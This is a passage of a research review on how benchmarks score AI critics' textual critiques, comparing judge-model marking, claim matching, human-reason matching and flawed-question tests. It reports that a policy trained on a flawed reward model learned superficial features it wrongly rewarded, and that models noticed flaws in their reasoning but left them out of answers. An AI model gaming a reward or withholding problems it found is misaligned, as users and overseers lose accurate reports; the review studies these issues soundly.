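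The same people did better than GPT-4-turbo at scoring responses, with a correlation of 67.69 against 63.54. They seem to have judged the responses slightly more accurately but written less about them. Lan and colleagues describe the annotators' comments as fewer, brief and general. They add that some annotators lacked specialist knowledge and that the group doesn't represent the best that people can do. Even so, the results show that a textual critique's mark depends heavily on thoroughness, and that a critic can assess responses well without getting a high mark.

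### One model in several roles

GPT-4-turbo drafted CriticEval's reference critiques and served as the judge. It also got the highest average score for textual critiques in the main results, 7.81, just below the 8 assigned to the references.

This arrangement could favour GPT-4 in two ways. A judge may give higher scores to writing that resembles its own. It may also miss the same errors as the critic, and if GPT-4 overlooked an error when drafting the reference too, the reference won't help the judge catch it. Lan and colleagues reply that people reviewed and revised the drafts, but concede that the drafts inevitably influenced the annotators on open-ended tasks such as chat.

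There is some evidence against strong favouritism. On corrections, GPT-4 as judge gave Qwen-Max (8.21) and GLM4 (8.10), both from other companies, higher marks than GPT-4-turbo (7.69). GPT-4-turbo led when Lan and colleagues checked corrected mathematics and programs without a judge, with 69.67% of its corrections passing. Correcting answers is a different skill from writing feedback, but this result makes it less likely that GPT-4-turbo's high marks came only from bias in the judge.

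A judge model might also reward a text merely for resembling the reference. *BenGER* tests this on 45 legal solutions, where the judge model gave lower scores than human graders did to solutions that shared many words with the reference. Nobody has shown that the same holds for critiques.

*MM-CRITIC* (Zeng, Luo and colleagues, 2025) has 4,471 responses to questions that combine text and images, covering more than 500 tasks. GPT-4o wrote the reference critiques, using the correct or reference answers and a scoring checklist. A later model, GPT-4.1, graded the critics' critiques against these references. As in CriticEval, the reference critique has a fixed score of 8. The critics also gave verdicts, which a program could check against the correctness labels.

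| Critic | Correct verdicts | Mean mark for text |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.5% | 8.51 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 82.9% | 8.22 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 83.1% | 8.10 |
| o4-mini | 90.0% | 7.93 |
| GPT-4o | 83.0% | 7.50 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 83.4% | 6.91 |

Three critics scored above the references. GPT-4o scored half a point below the references it had written, perhaps because it no longer had the answers. The most accurate critic, o4-mini, ranked fourth for the text of its critiques. Correcting responses was harder, and even Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged only 7.79 on that task.

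Both GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 come from OpenAI, so Zeng and colleagues repeated part of the test with references from Gemini 2.5 Flash and with either GPT-4.1 or Claude Sonnet 4 as judge. The ranking of five critics stayed the same, except that o4-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had been only 0.17 apart, changed places under the Claude judge.

This is good evidence that the ranking doesn't depend on one company's style, but it can't rule out a preference that all judge models share, which only a comparison with human marks would reveal. In *HoWToBench* (2026), a benchmark of writing ability, five judge models agreed closely with one another, but some of them agreed poorly with human experts.

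### Whether long critiques get higher marks

Length is a likely shared preference, since researchers have often found that judge models favour longer text. Lan and colleagues plotted each critic's average mark against the number of different tokens (words or parts of words) in its critiques and found almost no relationship. They attribute this to their concise reference critiques, which give the judge examples of good critiques that are short.

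Zeng and colleagues found that marks rose with critique length, and that no critic that wrote short critiques averaged above 8. In the clearest case, the smaller of the two Qwen models scored 1.3 points higher than the larger, although their verdicts were about equally accurate. They attribute this to the smaller model's longer critiques. Some critics wrote long step-by-step explanations even when the prompt asked for a brief answer, so the marking may have rewarded them for ignoring an instruction.

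The two results may differ because the benchmarks used different judges, references and measures of length. Counting unique tokens, for instance, largely ignores repetition. Neither result shows whether judges reward length itself, because a longer critique may also find more faults. Researchers could test this by padding a critique without adding any new point and checking whether its score rises.

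### When critics pass the anchor

A score of 8 means that the judge considers a critique as good as the stored reference, which a model wrote. The human expertise in the references comes mainly from the answers and the checklist, and a reference may be better or worse than what a person would write. Zeng and colleagues say that 8 represents "human levels", which would mean that three models wrote better critiques than people in 2025. In CriticEval, however, GPT-4 graded people's own critiques against a similar anchor, and their average scores ranged from 5.22 to 6.63 depending on the task.

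A mark above 8 is harder to trust than one below it. The judge can detect faults that a critique has missed by comparing it with the reference, but when the critique mentions a fault that isn't in the reference, the judge has to work out whether the fault is real. GPT-4 had a similar problem when it marked Shepherd down for finding a genuine error.

CriticEval's reliability tests provide little evidence about such cases. On comparisons, for example, the critics whose critiques were checked by people scored about 5 or less on average, so most of those critiques were probably well below the anchor. A new test would need critiques that experts consider better than the references.

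The scale also has seven points below the anchor and only two above it, so a critic slightly better than the reference and one far better must both score between 8 and 10. An average such as 8.51 doesn't show how often the critic beat the reference. A critic that scored 9 on most items and 5 on a few could have the same average as one that alternated between 8 and 9. Publishing the share of critiques that scored above 8 would help distinguish the two.

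*HoWToBench* uses a different scale, on which 1 to 4 means worse than the reference, 5 to 7 comparable and 8 to 10 superior. This provides more scores for texts that are better than the reference, though a judge still has to recognize them. An 8 therefore means something different here than in CriticEval.

Lan and colleagues plan to replace a reference whenever a stronger model produces a better critique. That would keep the benchmark difficult, but a critique would then have to be better than before to score an 8. To compare new critics with old ones, researchers would have to regrade the old critiques against the new references.

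## Matching a critique's claims one by one

Another way to grade a textual critique is to split it into single claims, check each one and count the results. A judge model still does the checking, but each decision is smaller. Anyone can also look up which claims the judge accepted, whereas a mark out of 10 doesn't show which parts of the critique earned it.

### Counting true and missing claims

*The Critique of Critique* introduced this method, called MetaCritique, in January 2024. GPT-4 writes a reference answer to the question and a reference critique of the response. It then splits the reference critique and the critique being evaluated into atomic information units, the smallest statements that make sense on their own. For example, the critique "The answer is wrong because flour isn't sweet" would contain two units.

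In the last step, GPT-4 labels the units. It checks each claim in the critic's text against the question, the response and the reference answer, and marks it true or false. It also checks whether the critic's text states or implies each unit of the reference critique. Two scores follow:

precision = true units in the critic's text / all units in the critic's text

recall = reference units that the critic's text covers / all reference units

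Precision measures correctness and recall measures completeness. F1 combines them with the formula already given for verdicts.

In one example, a model has to fill the gap in a sentence saying that Kevin is far more physically versatile than Nick because somebody is an injured athlete in bed. The response fills in Kevin, but the right answer is Nick. A critique by the small model Vicuna-33B calls the answer correct and asks for a clearer justification. GPT-4 finds seven units in this critique and accepts five, including the statement that Nick is injured and confined to bed. The critique covers two of the five reference units. Precision is therefore 5/7, recall is 2/5 and F1 is 20/39, or 0.51. (The paper prints 10/39, half of what its own formula gives.)

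The critique gets the verdict wrong, but its F1 is not far below 0.58, the average in the paper's test set. Every unit counts equally, so the five true units outweigh the false statement that the answer is correct. A benchmark that collected only verdicts would score this critique zero.

To test the method, two postgraduate students labelled the units for 300 critiques of 100 responses, and a third reviewed their work. GPT-4's labels matched the students' labels 85% to 89% of the time. Another person labelled a sample of 100 units and matched the students' labels 85% to 90% of the time. Without the reference answer, GPT-4's accuracy in checking claims from model-written critiques fell from 88% to 81%.

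The resulting F1 scores correlated with the human scores at 0.84 for critiques by people and 0.89 for critiques by models, compared with 0.51 and 0.39 when GPT-4 gave each critique a single score. Weaker open models still reached 0.73 and 0.71 by counting claims.

This comparison favours claim counting, however, because the students worked from GPT-4's references and units, and the paper calculated the human scores with the same F1 formula. The figures show that GPT-4 labels units about as well as a person does, but not that F1 matches people's overall opinion of a critique. Some support for F1 comes from a separate experiment in which GPT-4 revised responses using two different critiques. The critique with the higher F1 tended to produce the better revision, and human evaluators confirmed this.

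Precision and recall are also useful separately, because critiques with similar F1 scores can differ in length and accuracy. Critiques by people contained 3.3 units on average, of which 88% were true, and covered 49% of the reference units. Critiques by models contained 8.1 units, of which 72% were true, and covered 53%. The average F1 was 0.58 for both groups.

### Weighting the errors

MetaCritique treats a false verdict like any other false claim. *Training Language Models to Critique with Multi-Agent Feedback* (Lan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives errors different weights. This paper has the same lead authors as CriticEval, but it describes MultiCritique, a method for producing critiques to train on.

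Four models critique each response as a list of units, with one flaw per unit. Each unit has fields for the flaw's location, a description, a suggested repair, the criterion the response violates, and the flaw's severity.

GPT-4 then reads all four critiques and sorts their units into seven quality categories, each for a different fault that a unit can have. Human annotators determined the categories and scored the severity of each from 1 to 5. These scores are separate from the severity field in each unit, which rates a fault in the response rather than in the critique. The sum of a critique's scores measures how bad it is.

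Lan and colleagues total the severities of the faulty units in each critique, and pair two critiques as a better and a worse example when their totals differ by more than 5. For example, a critique with two faulty units of severities 4 and 3 has a total of 7, and a critique with a single faulty unit of severity 1 has a total of 1, so these two would form a pair.

The sum is weaker than F1 in one respect, because it covers only the units that a critique contains. A long critique therefore has more chances to add to its total, and an empty one would total 0. A further filter may catch some of these cases. Four small models revise the response using each critique, and a pair stays in the dataset only if the critique with the lower total also leads to better revisions on average.

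### Matching the critic's reasons with people's

In both methods, models write the references. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, February 2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team and two universities, instead starts from reasons given by people. It uses HelpSteer3, a public dataset in which experts compared two responses to the same request and explained their preference.

Wang and colleagues built HelpSteer3-Atomic, a set of 1,000 items with 250 from each of four areas: general conversation, programming, science and mathematics, and multilingual tasks. They used GPT-5 to merge the comments on each item and split them into separate points, keeping specific problems and dropping praise, vague remarks and contradictions. They kept only items with three to seven points, and the average is 4.4. They checked 93 of the splits by hand.

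In one item, a user insists that a "Geoffrey Hurd" admitted to having been hypnotized by Margaret Thatcher. GPT-5 extracted three points from the comments: the worse response claims, without evidence, that Geoffrey Howe may have called himself "mesmerized", doesn't refute the hypnosis story, and digresses into the difference between metaphor and literal speech. GPT-5 discarded a remark that the other response was less subjective.

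The critic compares the two responses, lists its reasons in order of importance and states its preference. Critics give a fixed number of reasons, such as five, so that none can gain by writing a longer list. A judge model, called MetaJudge, then scores how fully the critic's reasons cover each human one, from 0 for a missing or vague point to 1 for a complete match. Each reason can match only one reason on the other list. Otherwise, a broad complaint such as "A ignores the instructions" could earn credit several times. The final measure is called rationale consistency:

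rationale consistency = (1/N) × Σ (S / H)

Here N is the number of items, H is the number of human reasons for an item, and S is the highest total score of any one-to-one matching. The measure is therefore a form of recall.

For example, a user asks for powerful advertisements with the message "Tips, play your game in advance to relieve stress" and a limit of 100, which the experts take to mean 100 characters. The experts prefer response B, as do OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini.

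| Human reason | o3 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|
| A leaves out the product name, "Tips" | Found | Missed |
| A uses hashtags, which don't suit advertisements | Missed | Missed |
| A exceeds 100 characters | Found | Missed |
| B leaves out the idea of playing in advance | Found | Missed |
| Score | 3/4 | 0/4 |

o3-mini praised B for its emoji and its clearly labelled options. It also gave B credit for the heading "Under 100 Characters", apparently without checking the length of either response. A benchmark that records only preferences would rate the two critics equally here.

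Wang and colleagues tested 19 models, and the best scored only about 0.4 on rationale consistency. Scores differed even between models that chose the preferred response about equally often. For example, o3-mini was about as accurate as o3, but its rationale consistency was almost 50% lower. Gemini 3 Flash also scored well below Gemini 3 Pro despite comparable accuracy. They call right choices with wrong reasons "deceptive alignment", a term that usually refers to a model hiding its aims. The test measures only the overlap between two lists of reasons, so it can't show whether a model intends to deceive.

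Two checks support the measure. When Wang and colleagues replaced the judge model, a version of Qwen3, with DeepSeek-R1, the new scores correlated almost perfectly with the old ones (R² = 0.983). They also built a second set of 207 creative-writing items with different annotators, and the models' ranking on it correlated at 0.85 with their ranking on the first set. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose to first place on the second set.

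The first check shows that two judge models match reasons in the same way, but both could still match them differently than a person would. The 0.4 is also hard to interpret without knowing how many of these reasons another expert would find. In the Thatcher item, for example, the third evaluator's comment, as printed in the paper, concerns only the unsupported claim about Howe, so that expert would recover one of the three points in the merged list.

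### Right preferences for the wrong reasons

Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *R-Align*, also published in February 2026, don't count every point. They ask whether the critic identified the decisive one. In their example, a user whose presentation went terribly receives two responses, one sympathetic and one clinical. The critic rightly prefers the sympathetic response, but only because it uses a bulleted list. Lai and colleagues call this spurious correctness and measure it as follows:

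spurious correctness = right preferences with wrong reasons / all right preferences

Google's Gemini 3 Pro wrote the reference reasons for three existing datasets. For HelpSteer3, it combined the experts' comments. RewardBench 2 and PPE-Preference record only which response is better, so Gemini was told the preferred one and worked out reasons for the preference. Gemini also judged whether each critic's explanation contained the core of the reference reasons. The table gives results on HelpSteer3 for models released in 2025.

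| Critic | Right preference | Wrong reasons, as a share of right preferences | Right preference and right reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 78.1% | 5.6% | 73.7% |
| GPT-5 with extended reasoning | 76.0% | 11.7% | 67.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 78.4% | 15.7% | 66.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 75.9% | 24.9% | 57.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 76.5% | 37.9% | 47.4% |
| RRM-32B | 74.7% | 59.0% | 30.6% |

The critics score within four points of each other on preferences but differ far more in their reasons. RRM-32B, a specialized model for comparing responses, gave the wrong explanation for more than half of its correct choices. Similarly, the human check in RealCritic found that about a quarter of the critiques with a correct verdict were poor.

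Gemini's first place is somewhat doubtful because Gemini also wrote the references and graded the explanations. Lai and colleagues compared its grading with human grading on 53 explanations and found close agreement (an F1 of 0.90), but another model wrote those explanations, so the comparison doesn't show how well Gemini grades its own.

Lai and colleagues' results look much better than MetaJudge's, although both papers use HelpSteer3. GPT-5 gave the wrong reasons for only about an eighth of its right choices in Lai and colleagues' test, while no model in MetaJudge recovered much more than 40% of the human reasons. The two results are compatible because a critic that names the most important fault but overlooks three smaller ones passes Lai and colleagues' test and scores only 1/4 in MetaJudge.

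Spurious correctness also has a drawback, because it ignores every item on which the critic chose the wrong response. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (Li, Liu and colleagues, October 2026) shows how misleading this can be. The paper measures eight aspects of a critic's performance, such as whether it notices omissions and whether its choice stays the same when the responses are reordered. The eighth is the quality of the critic's explanations, which is scored only when its choice is right.

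In their test set, GPT-4o inserted a known error into one response of each pair. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then checked whether the critic's explanation identified the relevant error or merely repeated the choice. On 245 hard items, GPT-4o-mini chose correctly only about 27% of the time, against 90% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Among those correct choices, 75.0% of GPT-4o-mini's had a good explanation, against 85.7% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's. The gap is much wider for the share of all items with both a correct choice and a good explanation, found by multiplying the two rates, which was 20.3% for GPT-4o-mini and 76.9% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The last column of the table above reports this kind of combined figure.

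The scores for explanations are too imprecise to show which of the two models explains its right choices better. The 95% confidence interval runs from 25% to 100% for GPT-4o-mini and from 57% to 100% for Claude. Li and colleagues also had one person check 120 of the evaluator's decisions, and that person agreed with 91.7% of them. In every disagreement, the evaluator had rejected an explanation that the person accepted, mostly when the planted error was an omission, so the true scores are probably somewhat higher. However, the person could see the evaluator's decisions, which may have increased the agreement.

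### Whether better reasons lead to better training

Many developers now train language models with generative reward models, which write an explanation before choosing between two responses. If explanations matter, a reward model that writes better explanations should train a better model, even when its preferences are no more accurate.

Lai and colleagues tested this with RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B, which choose the right response about equally often. On HelpSteer3, the rate of spurious correctness was 59.0% for RRM-32B and 40.0% for Qwen3-14B. Each model supplied the rewards for training a copy of Qwen3-8B. The rewards rose steadily for both copies, but on independent tests the copy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving while the other got much worse. Lai and colleagues suggest that the copy trained with RRM-32B learned to produce superficial features that the model wrongly rewarded.

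Lai and colleagues then compared several reward models. The share of right preferences with right reasons correlated with the trained models' average test results at 0.92 to 0.96, depending on the dataset, while plain accuracy correlated at only 0.22 to 0.38. The difference is large, but the comparison covers only about seven reward models, two of which they had trained to give reasons that match Gemini's. With so few models, a single failure like RRM-32B's can raise a correlation considerably.

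The controlled experiment is more convincing. It compared reward models trained from the same starting point, some rewarded for the right preference alone and others only when their reasons were right too. Models then trained with the smaller reward model averaged 57.6 across eight tests if it had been rewarded for preference alone, and 59.7 if its reasons also had to be right. With the larger reward model, the averages were 59.4 and 61.7.

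Wang and colleagues ran a similar experiment with human reasons. In training they don't limit the number of reasons, and they replace recall with average precision, which also depends on the order of the list. At each matched reason in the critic's list, they calculate the share of reasons so far that have matched, then add up these shares and divide by the number of human reasons. If there are four human reasons and the critic's first and third reasons match, the score is (1/1 + 2/3) / 4, or 0.42. If the fourth and fifth match instead, it is (1/4 + 2/5) / 4, or 0.16. A wrong preference reduces the reward to zero, even if the reasons match.

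Rewarding preferences alone lowered rationale consistency from 0.25 to 0.21, while the combined reward raised it to 0.37. Explanations that praise one response without comparing it with the other rose from 18% to 62% of all reasons under the preference-only reward, and almost disappeared under the combined reward. A model trained with the combined reward model scored 69.1% on a creative-writing test, versus 62.0% with the preference-only version.

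Wang and colleagues also tried rewarding the reward model only for its reasons, and it then produced preferences that contradicted them. A critic can therefore give good reasons and still make a choice that doesn't follow from them, so a benchmark that grades the reasons also has to record the choice.

Human critiques are expensive, so other researchers have tried to extend a small set of them to items that have none. RM-NLHF, a 2026 training method, rewards a critic for writing critiques similar to human ones, and trains a second model to predict this reward for items without a human critique. In *EnGRICH* (October 2026), Li, Wang and colleagues object that a single similarity score discards the details of the critique. They train a model on 12,000 human critiques to write a checklist of key points, then apply it to another 48,000 items that record only a preference.

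A second component labels each key point as matched, missing or incorrect in the critic's text. With m, u and e as the numbers of points in these groups, the score is

Keypoint-F1 = 2m / (2m + u + 2e)

If a critic matches three of five points, omits one and misstates one, it scores 6/9, or 0.67. If it omits both of the remaining points instead, it scores 6/8, or 0.75, so misstating a point lowers the score more than omitting it.

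Starting from Google's Gemma3-12B, EnGRICH averaged 70.3% accuracy on seven preference benchmarks, compared with 67.4% for training on preferences alone and 67.2% for RM-NLHF. Li and colleagues also had GPT-5.5 compare the model's critiques with human ones on HelpSteer3. When the model preferred the right response, its main argument agreed poorly with the human one in 17.1% of cases, compared with 25.8% without the reward for key points.

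The same critiques scored only 19.4 out of 100 when GPT-5.5 compared all their points with the human ones, even though this measure uses only items on which every model chose the right response. As with R-Align and MetaJudge, the critics agreed with people much more often on the main argument than on the full list of points.

### Valid points that people missed

Scoring a critic by how many of the experts' reasons it recovers assumes that those reasons are complete. Suppose the experts give four reasons, and two critics both find the same two. One critic also finds three real faults that the experts missed, while the other invents three faults. Both get a rationale consistency of 0.5.

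MetaCritique scores these critics differently because it checks precision against the question and the reference answer, not the reference critique. If its checks are correct and each reason counts as one unit, the first critic has a precision of 5/5 and an F1 of 0.67, while the second has a precision of 2/5 and an F1 of 0.44. The first critic still gets no extra recall for correct points that are missing from the reference critique. EnGRICH gives both critics the same Keypoint-F1 because points outside its checklist don't affect that score.

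The assumption can do more harm in training. Under average precision, an unmatched reason lowers the reward if it comes before a matched one. A critic that puts an original but valid objection first therefore learns to move it down the list or leave it out.

*The Critique of Critique* acknowledges that recall doesn't suit creative tasks, where many different suggestions can be good and nobody can collect them all. Lai and colleagues accept that a preference can have several valid justifications, but consider this more a theoretical problem than a practical one. They note that the strongest models rarely fail their test, and take this as a sign that good preference data has a fairly objective logic. Wang and colleagues don't address the problem directly, and the limitations they discuss concern the cost of human annotation.

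Lai and colleagues' argument is weakened by their use of Gemini to write the reference reasons for two of their datasets. Low failure rates may simply mean that leading models notice the same things as Gemini. Their results give this some support, since all the GPT-5, Gemini and Claude models they tested had higher rates of spurious correctness on HelpSteer3, where people wrote the reasons, than on the two datasets with Gemini's reasons. For GPT-5 with extended reasoning, the rates were 11.7% on HelpSteer3 and 3.4% and 6.9% on the other two. The datasets also differ in other ways, so this doesn't prove that the source of the reasons caused the gap.

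The limit of five reasons matters less. A critic with five slots can recover at most 5/6 of a six-point list and 5/7 of a seven-point one. Even if every item had seven points, a perfect critic would score 0.71, so the limit can't explain why the best models reach only 0.4. It does put original points at a greater disadvantage, though, because each one takes a slot that could have gone to a human reason.

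Experts could read the reasons that matched nothing in the human lists and mark each as valid or invalid. If many were valid, the low scores would partly reflect gaps in those lists.

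## How many kinds of critique are tested

A critic can give sound reasons for preferring one response but be unable to fix the other. Many benchmarks include only one kind of task, so they would not reveal this. Lan and colleagues distinguish four kinds, which they call critique dimensions.

| Critique dimension | What the critic receives | What the critic produces |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback | A question and one response | A score or verdict, a text, or both |
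| Comparison | A question and two responses | A preference, a text, or both |
| Correction | A question and a response, with or without feedback | A better response |
| Meta-feedback | A question, a response and a piece of feedback | A score for the feedback, a text, or both |

In meta-feedback, the least familiar of these, a critic scores feedback on a response. In one CriticEval item, a user asks how to detail a car, which means to clean it thoroughly. The response explains how to remove the fuel tank, strip out the interior and take the engine apart. The feedback praises the clear instructions and suggests that the response also mention washing the car first. Three people gave this feedback 6, 5 and 4, and the stored label is the average, 5. A critic would have a good case for giving the lowest possible score, because the feedback overlooks that the response dismantles the car. But that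 score would be further from the label than any of the three people's scores.

Elsewhere, "dimension" often means a quality criterion, such as the four used by SummEval's raters, which include fluency and relevance. Lan and colleagues count SummEval as having one dimension, since every rating is feedback on a single summary. Their own annotators also use several criteria, such as fluency and accuracy for translations, but a critic can apply all of them within one piece of feedback.

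### Which benchmarks test which kinds

Most benchmarks cover one dimension of critique, by Lan and colleagues' count. Luo and colleagues' benchmark, Shepherd's test set, UltraFeedback and MetaCritique all test feedback. VL-RewardBench instead tests comparison by having critics choose between two responses to a question about an image.

Auto-J's test set covers two dimensions, with 1,392 items for comparison and 232 for written feedback. This suits a model that grades other models' work but doesn't have to correct it. Lin and colleagues' benchmark also covers two, feedback and correction, which suits research on models that improve their own answers. Zeng and colleagues' MM-CRITIC covers feedback (which they call basic critique), comparison and correction. Only CriticEval covers meta-feedback as well as these three.

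However, CriticEval covers its four dimensions unevenly. It collects scores for meta-feedback but no texts, because Lan and colleagues considered the task too complex and left the texts for later research. They also omit critiques of comparisons and of corrections, reasoning that self-improvement doesn't require them. Other possible dimensions include comparing two pieces of feedback, as the graders of Shepherd's critiques did, and correcting flawed feedback.

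In the meta-feedback task, the critic sees the reference critique, as the judge model does. This makes the task a good test of whether a model could serve as CriticEval's judge, but a weaker test of whether it could tell users which critiques to trust, since users normally have no reference critique.

### Whether correction is a kind of critique

Lan and colleagues count correction as part of critique, Luo and colleagues don't, and Lin and colleagues treat the two as separate skills. The broad definition suits self-improvement, because a model that finds its errors but can't fix them won't produce better answers. But a model can correct a response without critiquing it, by ignoring the response and solving the problem again.

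In Lin and colleagues' 2024 results, answering questions from scratch often worked better than critiquing and correcting stored responses. GPT-3.5 got 62.72% of the questions right from scratch, but only 51.24% when it critiqued the stored responses and then corrected them. The stored responses were right 48.37% of the time, which is the score a model would get by returning them all unchanged. With worked examples in the prompt, 11 of the 15 models scored lower than that, which means they introduced more errors than they fixed.

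When Lin and colleagues had the models revise only the responses that were wrong, all 15 scored above 48.37, and GPT-3.5 reached 61.22%. Much of the difficulty was therefore knowing when to leave a response alone. A correction score measures both that decision and the ability to solve the problem, and a critic can do well on both without being able to explain what was wrong.

CriticEval's main correction task requires even less fault-finding, because the critic receives feedback that people have already checked. Corrections averaged 7.12 out of 10 with this feedback, 5.48 with the models' own feedback, and 5.16 with none. The 7.12 mainly measures how well a model applies someone else's critique. This is worth testing, but a benchmark should report it separately from the ability to find faults.

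### Which kind is hardest

Lan and colleagues conclude from the average marks the judge model gave in 2024 that correction is the easiest dimension, followed by feedback and then comparison. Other figures in their paper are less consistent.

| Dimension | Average mark, all models | GPT-4-turbo's mark | People's mark | Revision rate for GPT-4's drafts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correction | 7.12 | 7.69 | 6.63 | 48.37% |
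| Feedback | 4.89 | 7.84 | 5.61 | 25.22% |
| Comparison | 4.58 | 7.89 | 5.22 | 34.83% |

The marks for critiques by people follow the same order as the averages, but the marks for GPT-4-turbo's critiques follow the opposite order by small margins. The last column shows how often annotators revised GPT-4's drafts of the references. They changed its corrections about twice as often as its feedback, which suggests that correction was the hardest of the three for GPT-4.

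These figures can differ because each mark measures the distance from a reference, and each dimension has its own references. Feedback loses marks if it misses faults that the reference lists. A corrected recipe may score as well as its reference without resembling it, as long as somebody could cook from it. A mark of 7 therefore doesn't represent the same level of skill in feedback as in correction.

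The averages also cover different subjects. The marks for correction come only from translation, chat, question answering, summaries and harmlessness, because a program checks the corrected mathematics and code. The marks for feedback and comparison include mathematics and programming, where they are much lower. On the five shared subjects, the averages are 6.18 for correction, 4.92 for feedback and 4.48 for comparison. The order stays the same, but the gap between correction and feedback shrinks from 2.23 points to 1.26. (The two sets of averages may not cover exactly the same models.)

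Zeng and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion about correction. The nine models they tested on both tasks averaged 7.46 for feedback and 5.80 for correction, and every one did worse on correction. The models had to identify the errors as well as correct them, and all the responses were of low or medium quality. The two findings are compatible if models can follow good feedback but struggle to repair a response without it. The drop from 7.12 to 5.48 in CriticEval supports this explanation.

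The difficulty of comparison depends on which responses a benchmark pairs. In CriticEval, where a critic must choose the better response in both orders to get credit, critics scored 39.73 on pairs of low and high quality and 29.80 on pairs of medium and high quality. In MM-CRITIC, GPT-4o chose the better response in 74.0% of low-high pairs, 58.9% of medium-high pairs and 84.8% of low-medium pairs. Eight of the nine critics did better on low-medium pairs than on low-high ones, where the difference in quality should be more obvious. Zeng and colleagues don't explain this, but GPT-4o assigned the quality scores, so some of them may be wrong.

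### Judging feedback and judging responses

The average correlation with human scores was 22.97 for meta-feedback and 35.75 for feedback. Lan and colleagues take this to mean that judging a critique is harder than judging a response. Both figures are rank correlations, so comparing them is better justified than comparing the marks.

But a correlation also depends on how varied the items are, since it is easier to rank a terrible response below a good one than to rank two similar ones. Lan and colleagues selected responses of widely different quality for feedback, but for meta-feedback they used critiques from four models they considered good critics. When they calculated the feedback correlation separately for low-, medium- and high-quality responses, the averages were 21.93, 23.10 and 20.62, about the same as for meta-feedback. Much of the gap may therefore come from the choice of items.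 GPT-4-turbo showed almost no gap even on the full sets, with 63.54 for feedback and 62.90 for meta-feedback.

The results by subject are more surprising.

| Measure, averaged over all models | Five open-ended subjects | Mathematics and programming |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback: mark for text | 4.92 | 3.19 |
| Feedback: correlation with human scores | 27.29 | 18.53 |
| Comparison: mark for text | 4.48 | 2.85 |
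| Meta-feedback: correlation with human scores | 3.12 | 23.06 |

As judges, models agree with people more about critiques of mathematics and programs than about other critiques, but they do worse on those subjects at feedback and comparison. The reference critique probably explains much of this. A critic that gives feedback on a program has to find the bug, but in the meta-feedback task the reference already identifies it, and the critic only has to check whether the feedback mentions it. Feedback on a translation or a chat response can be good without making the same points as the reference. The correlation for translation was slightly negative, at −2.93.

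These results don't show how well the models would judge mathematical critiques without a reference. Lan and colleagues removed the references in one experiment but reported its results for all subjects together.

### What an overall score hides

Lan and colleagues compute an overall score for scalar tasks and another for texts, which is the average mark for feedback, comparison and correction. Results for two commercial models from Chinese companies show how much the scalar score can miss.

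| Scalar result | MiniMax abab5 | Baichuan2 Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback (correlation) | 40.54 | 53.92 |
| Comparison (right in both orders) | 42.00 | 21.56 |
| Correction (share that pass) | 43.67 | 47.34 |
| Meta-feedback (correlation) | 28.55 | 43.30 |
| Overall | 55.05 | 54.38 |

The overall scores differ by less than a point, but MiniMax's model chose the better response almost twice as often, while Baichuan's was clearly better at scoring both responses and feedback. Which model suits a developer depends on whether they need a critic to choose between drafts or to give scores.

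Rescaling the correlations to run from 0 to 100 also gives the dimensions unequal weight, even though the overall score is an average of four numbers. A 10-point gain in a correlation raises its rescaled value by 5 and the overall score by 1.25, while a 10-point gain on comparison or correction raises the overall score by 2.5. An improvement in judging critiques therefore counts half as much as an equally large improvement in choosing between responses.

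Correction has little influence on how models rank in the score for texts. It adds a similar amount to every model's total, so most of the differences come from the other two dimensions. Among the 13 models in the paper's main results, correction marks range only from 6.02 to 7.72, while feedback marks range from 3.44 to 7.84.

### Critique that nobody requested

In all four dimensions, the model is prompted to judge or improve something, but users often don't ask for this. Someone who asks a question based on a mistake usually doesn't know about the mistake, so an assistant has to point it out without being asked. Two benchmarks from Jilin University plant flaws in questions to test whether models do this. The model has to object to the question itself instead of critiquing a response.

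*MMPCBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses questions that normally come with images. One asks for the name of a structure at the base of the skull, but the image is a geometric diagram. GPT-5.2 confidently named a structure, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 pointed out the mismatch and asked for clarification.

The benchmark's questions come from existing test sets. Language models and image-processing tools introduced 12 kinds of flaw into them, including missing images, contradictions between text and picture, and diagrams with important parts blurred. This produced about 12,000 candidates. Two models that had not written the candidate checked that it contained the intended flaw and was unanswerable, and graduate students then reviewed those that passed. The final set has 3,146 items.

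Three judge models decide whether an answer explicitly points out that something is wrong. An answer that silently repairs the question counts as a miss. If the answer does object, the judges grade its diagnosis and its remedy from 0 to 2. A remedy can be a correction, a request for clarification or a refusal. The overall score is

quality = detection rate × (diagnosis / 2 + remedy / 2) / 2

GPT-5.1 objected to 31.7% of the questions. Its objections were nearly always good, with average grades of 1.79 for diagnosis and 1.95 for remedy, but it raised too few of them. Its score is therefore 31.7 × (0.895 + 0.975) / 2, or 29.6 out of 100.

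Across 14 models, most released in 2025, detection averaged 33.2% and overall quality averaged 26.1. The largest Qwen3-VL model did best, with 60.0% for detection and 47.4 for quality. The models objected most readily to questions that no available evidence could answer, such as those about the future, and quality on these questions averaged 65.4. Quality averaged only 12.9 on questions with ambiguous or unclear wording.

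For five of the models, Li and colleagues also examined the reasoning written before the answer. On average, the models identified 47% of the flaws in their reasoning but mentioned only 28% in their final answers. They left out an average of 46% of the flaws they had identified, so their low detection rates understate their ability to find flaws. They would probably have received credit for these omitted flaws on a benchmark that explicitly requested a critique.

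*RPCBench* (Chen, Wu and Chang, 2026) has 4,623 flawed requests for recommendations of films, news, local businesses, sports products and books. The model receives a record of the user's past choices and of the available items. In one example, the user wants a book with type larger than 12 points, but the record doesn't list type sizes. A model that overlooks this recommends a book and invents the size. Because all the items in the main test are flawed, a model that objected to every request would have a detection rate of 100%, so the benchmark includes a check for this.

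GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the requests in pairs, first a sound one and then a similar one with a flaw. On 400 of these pairs, the 11 tested models objected to 49.45% of the flawed requests and only 0.55% of the sound ones. This low rate of false alarms leaves room to make the models object more often.

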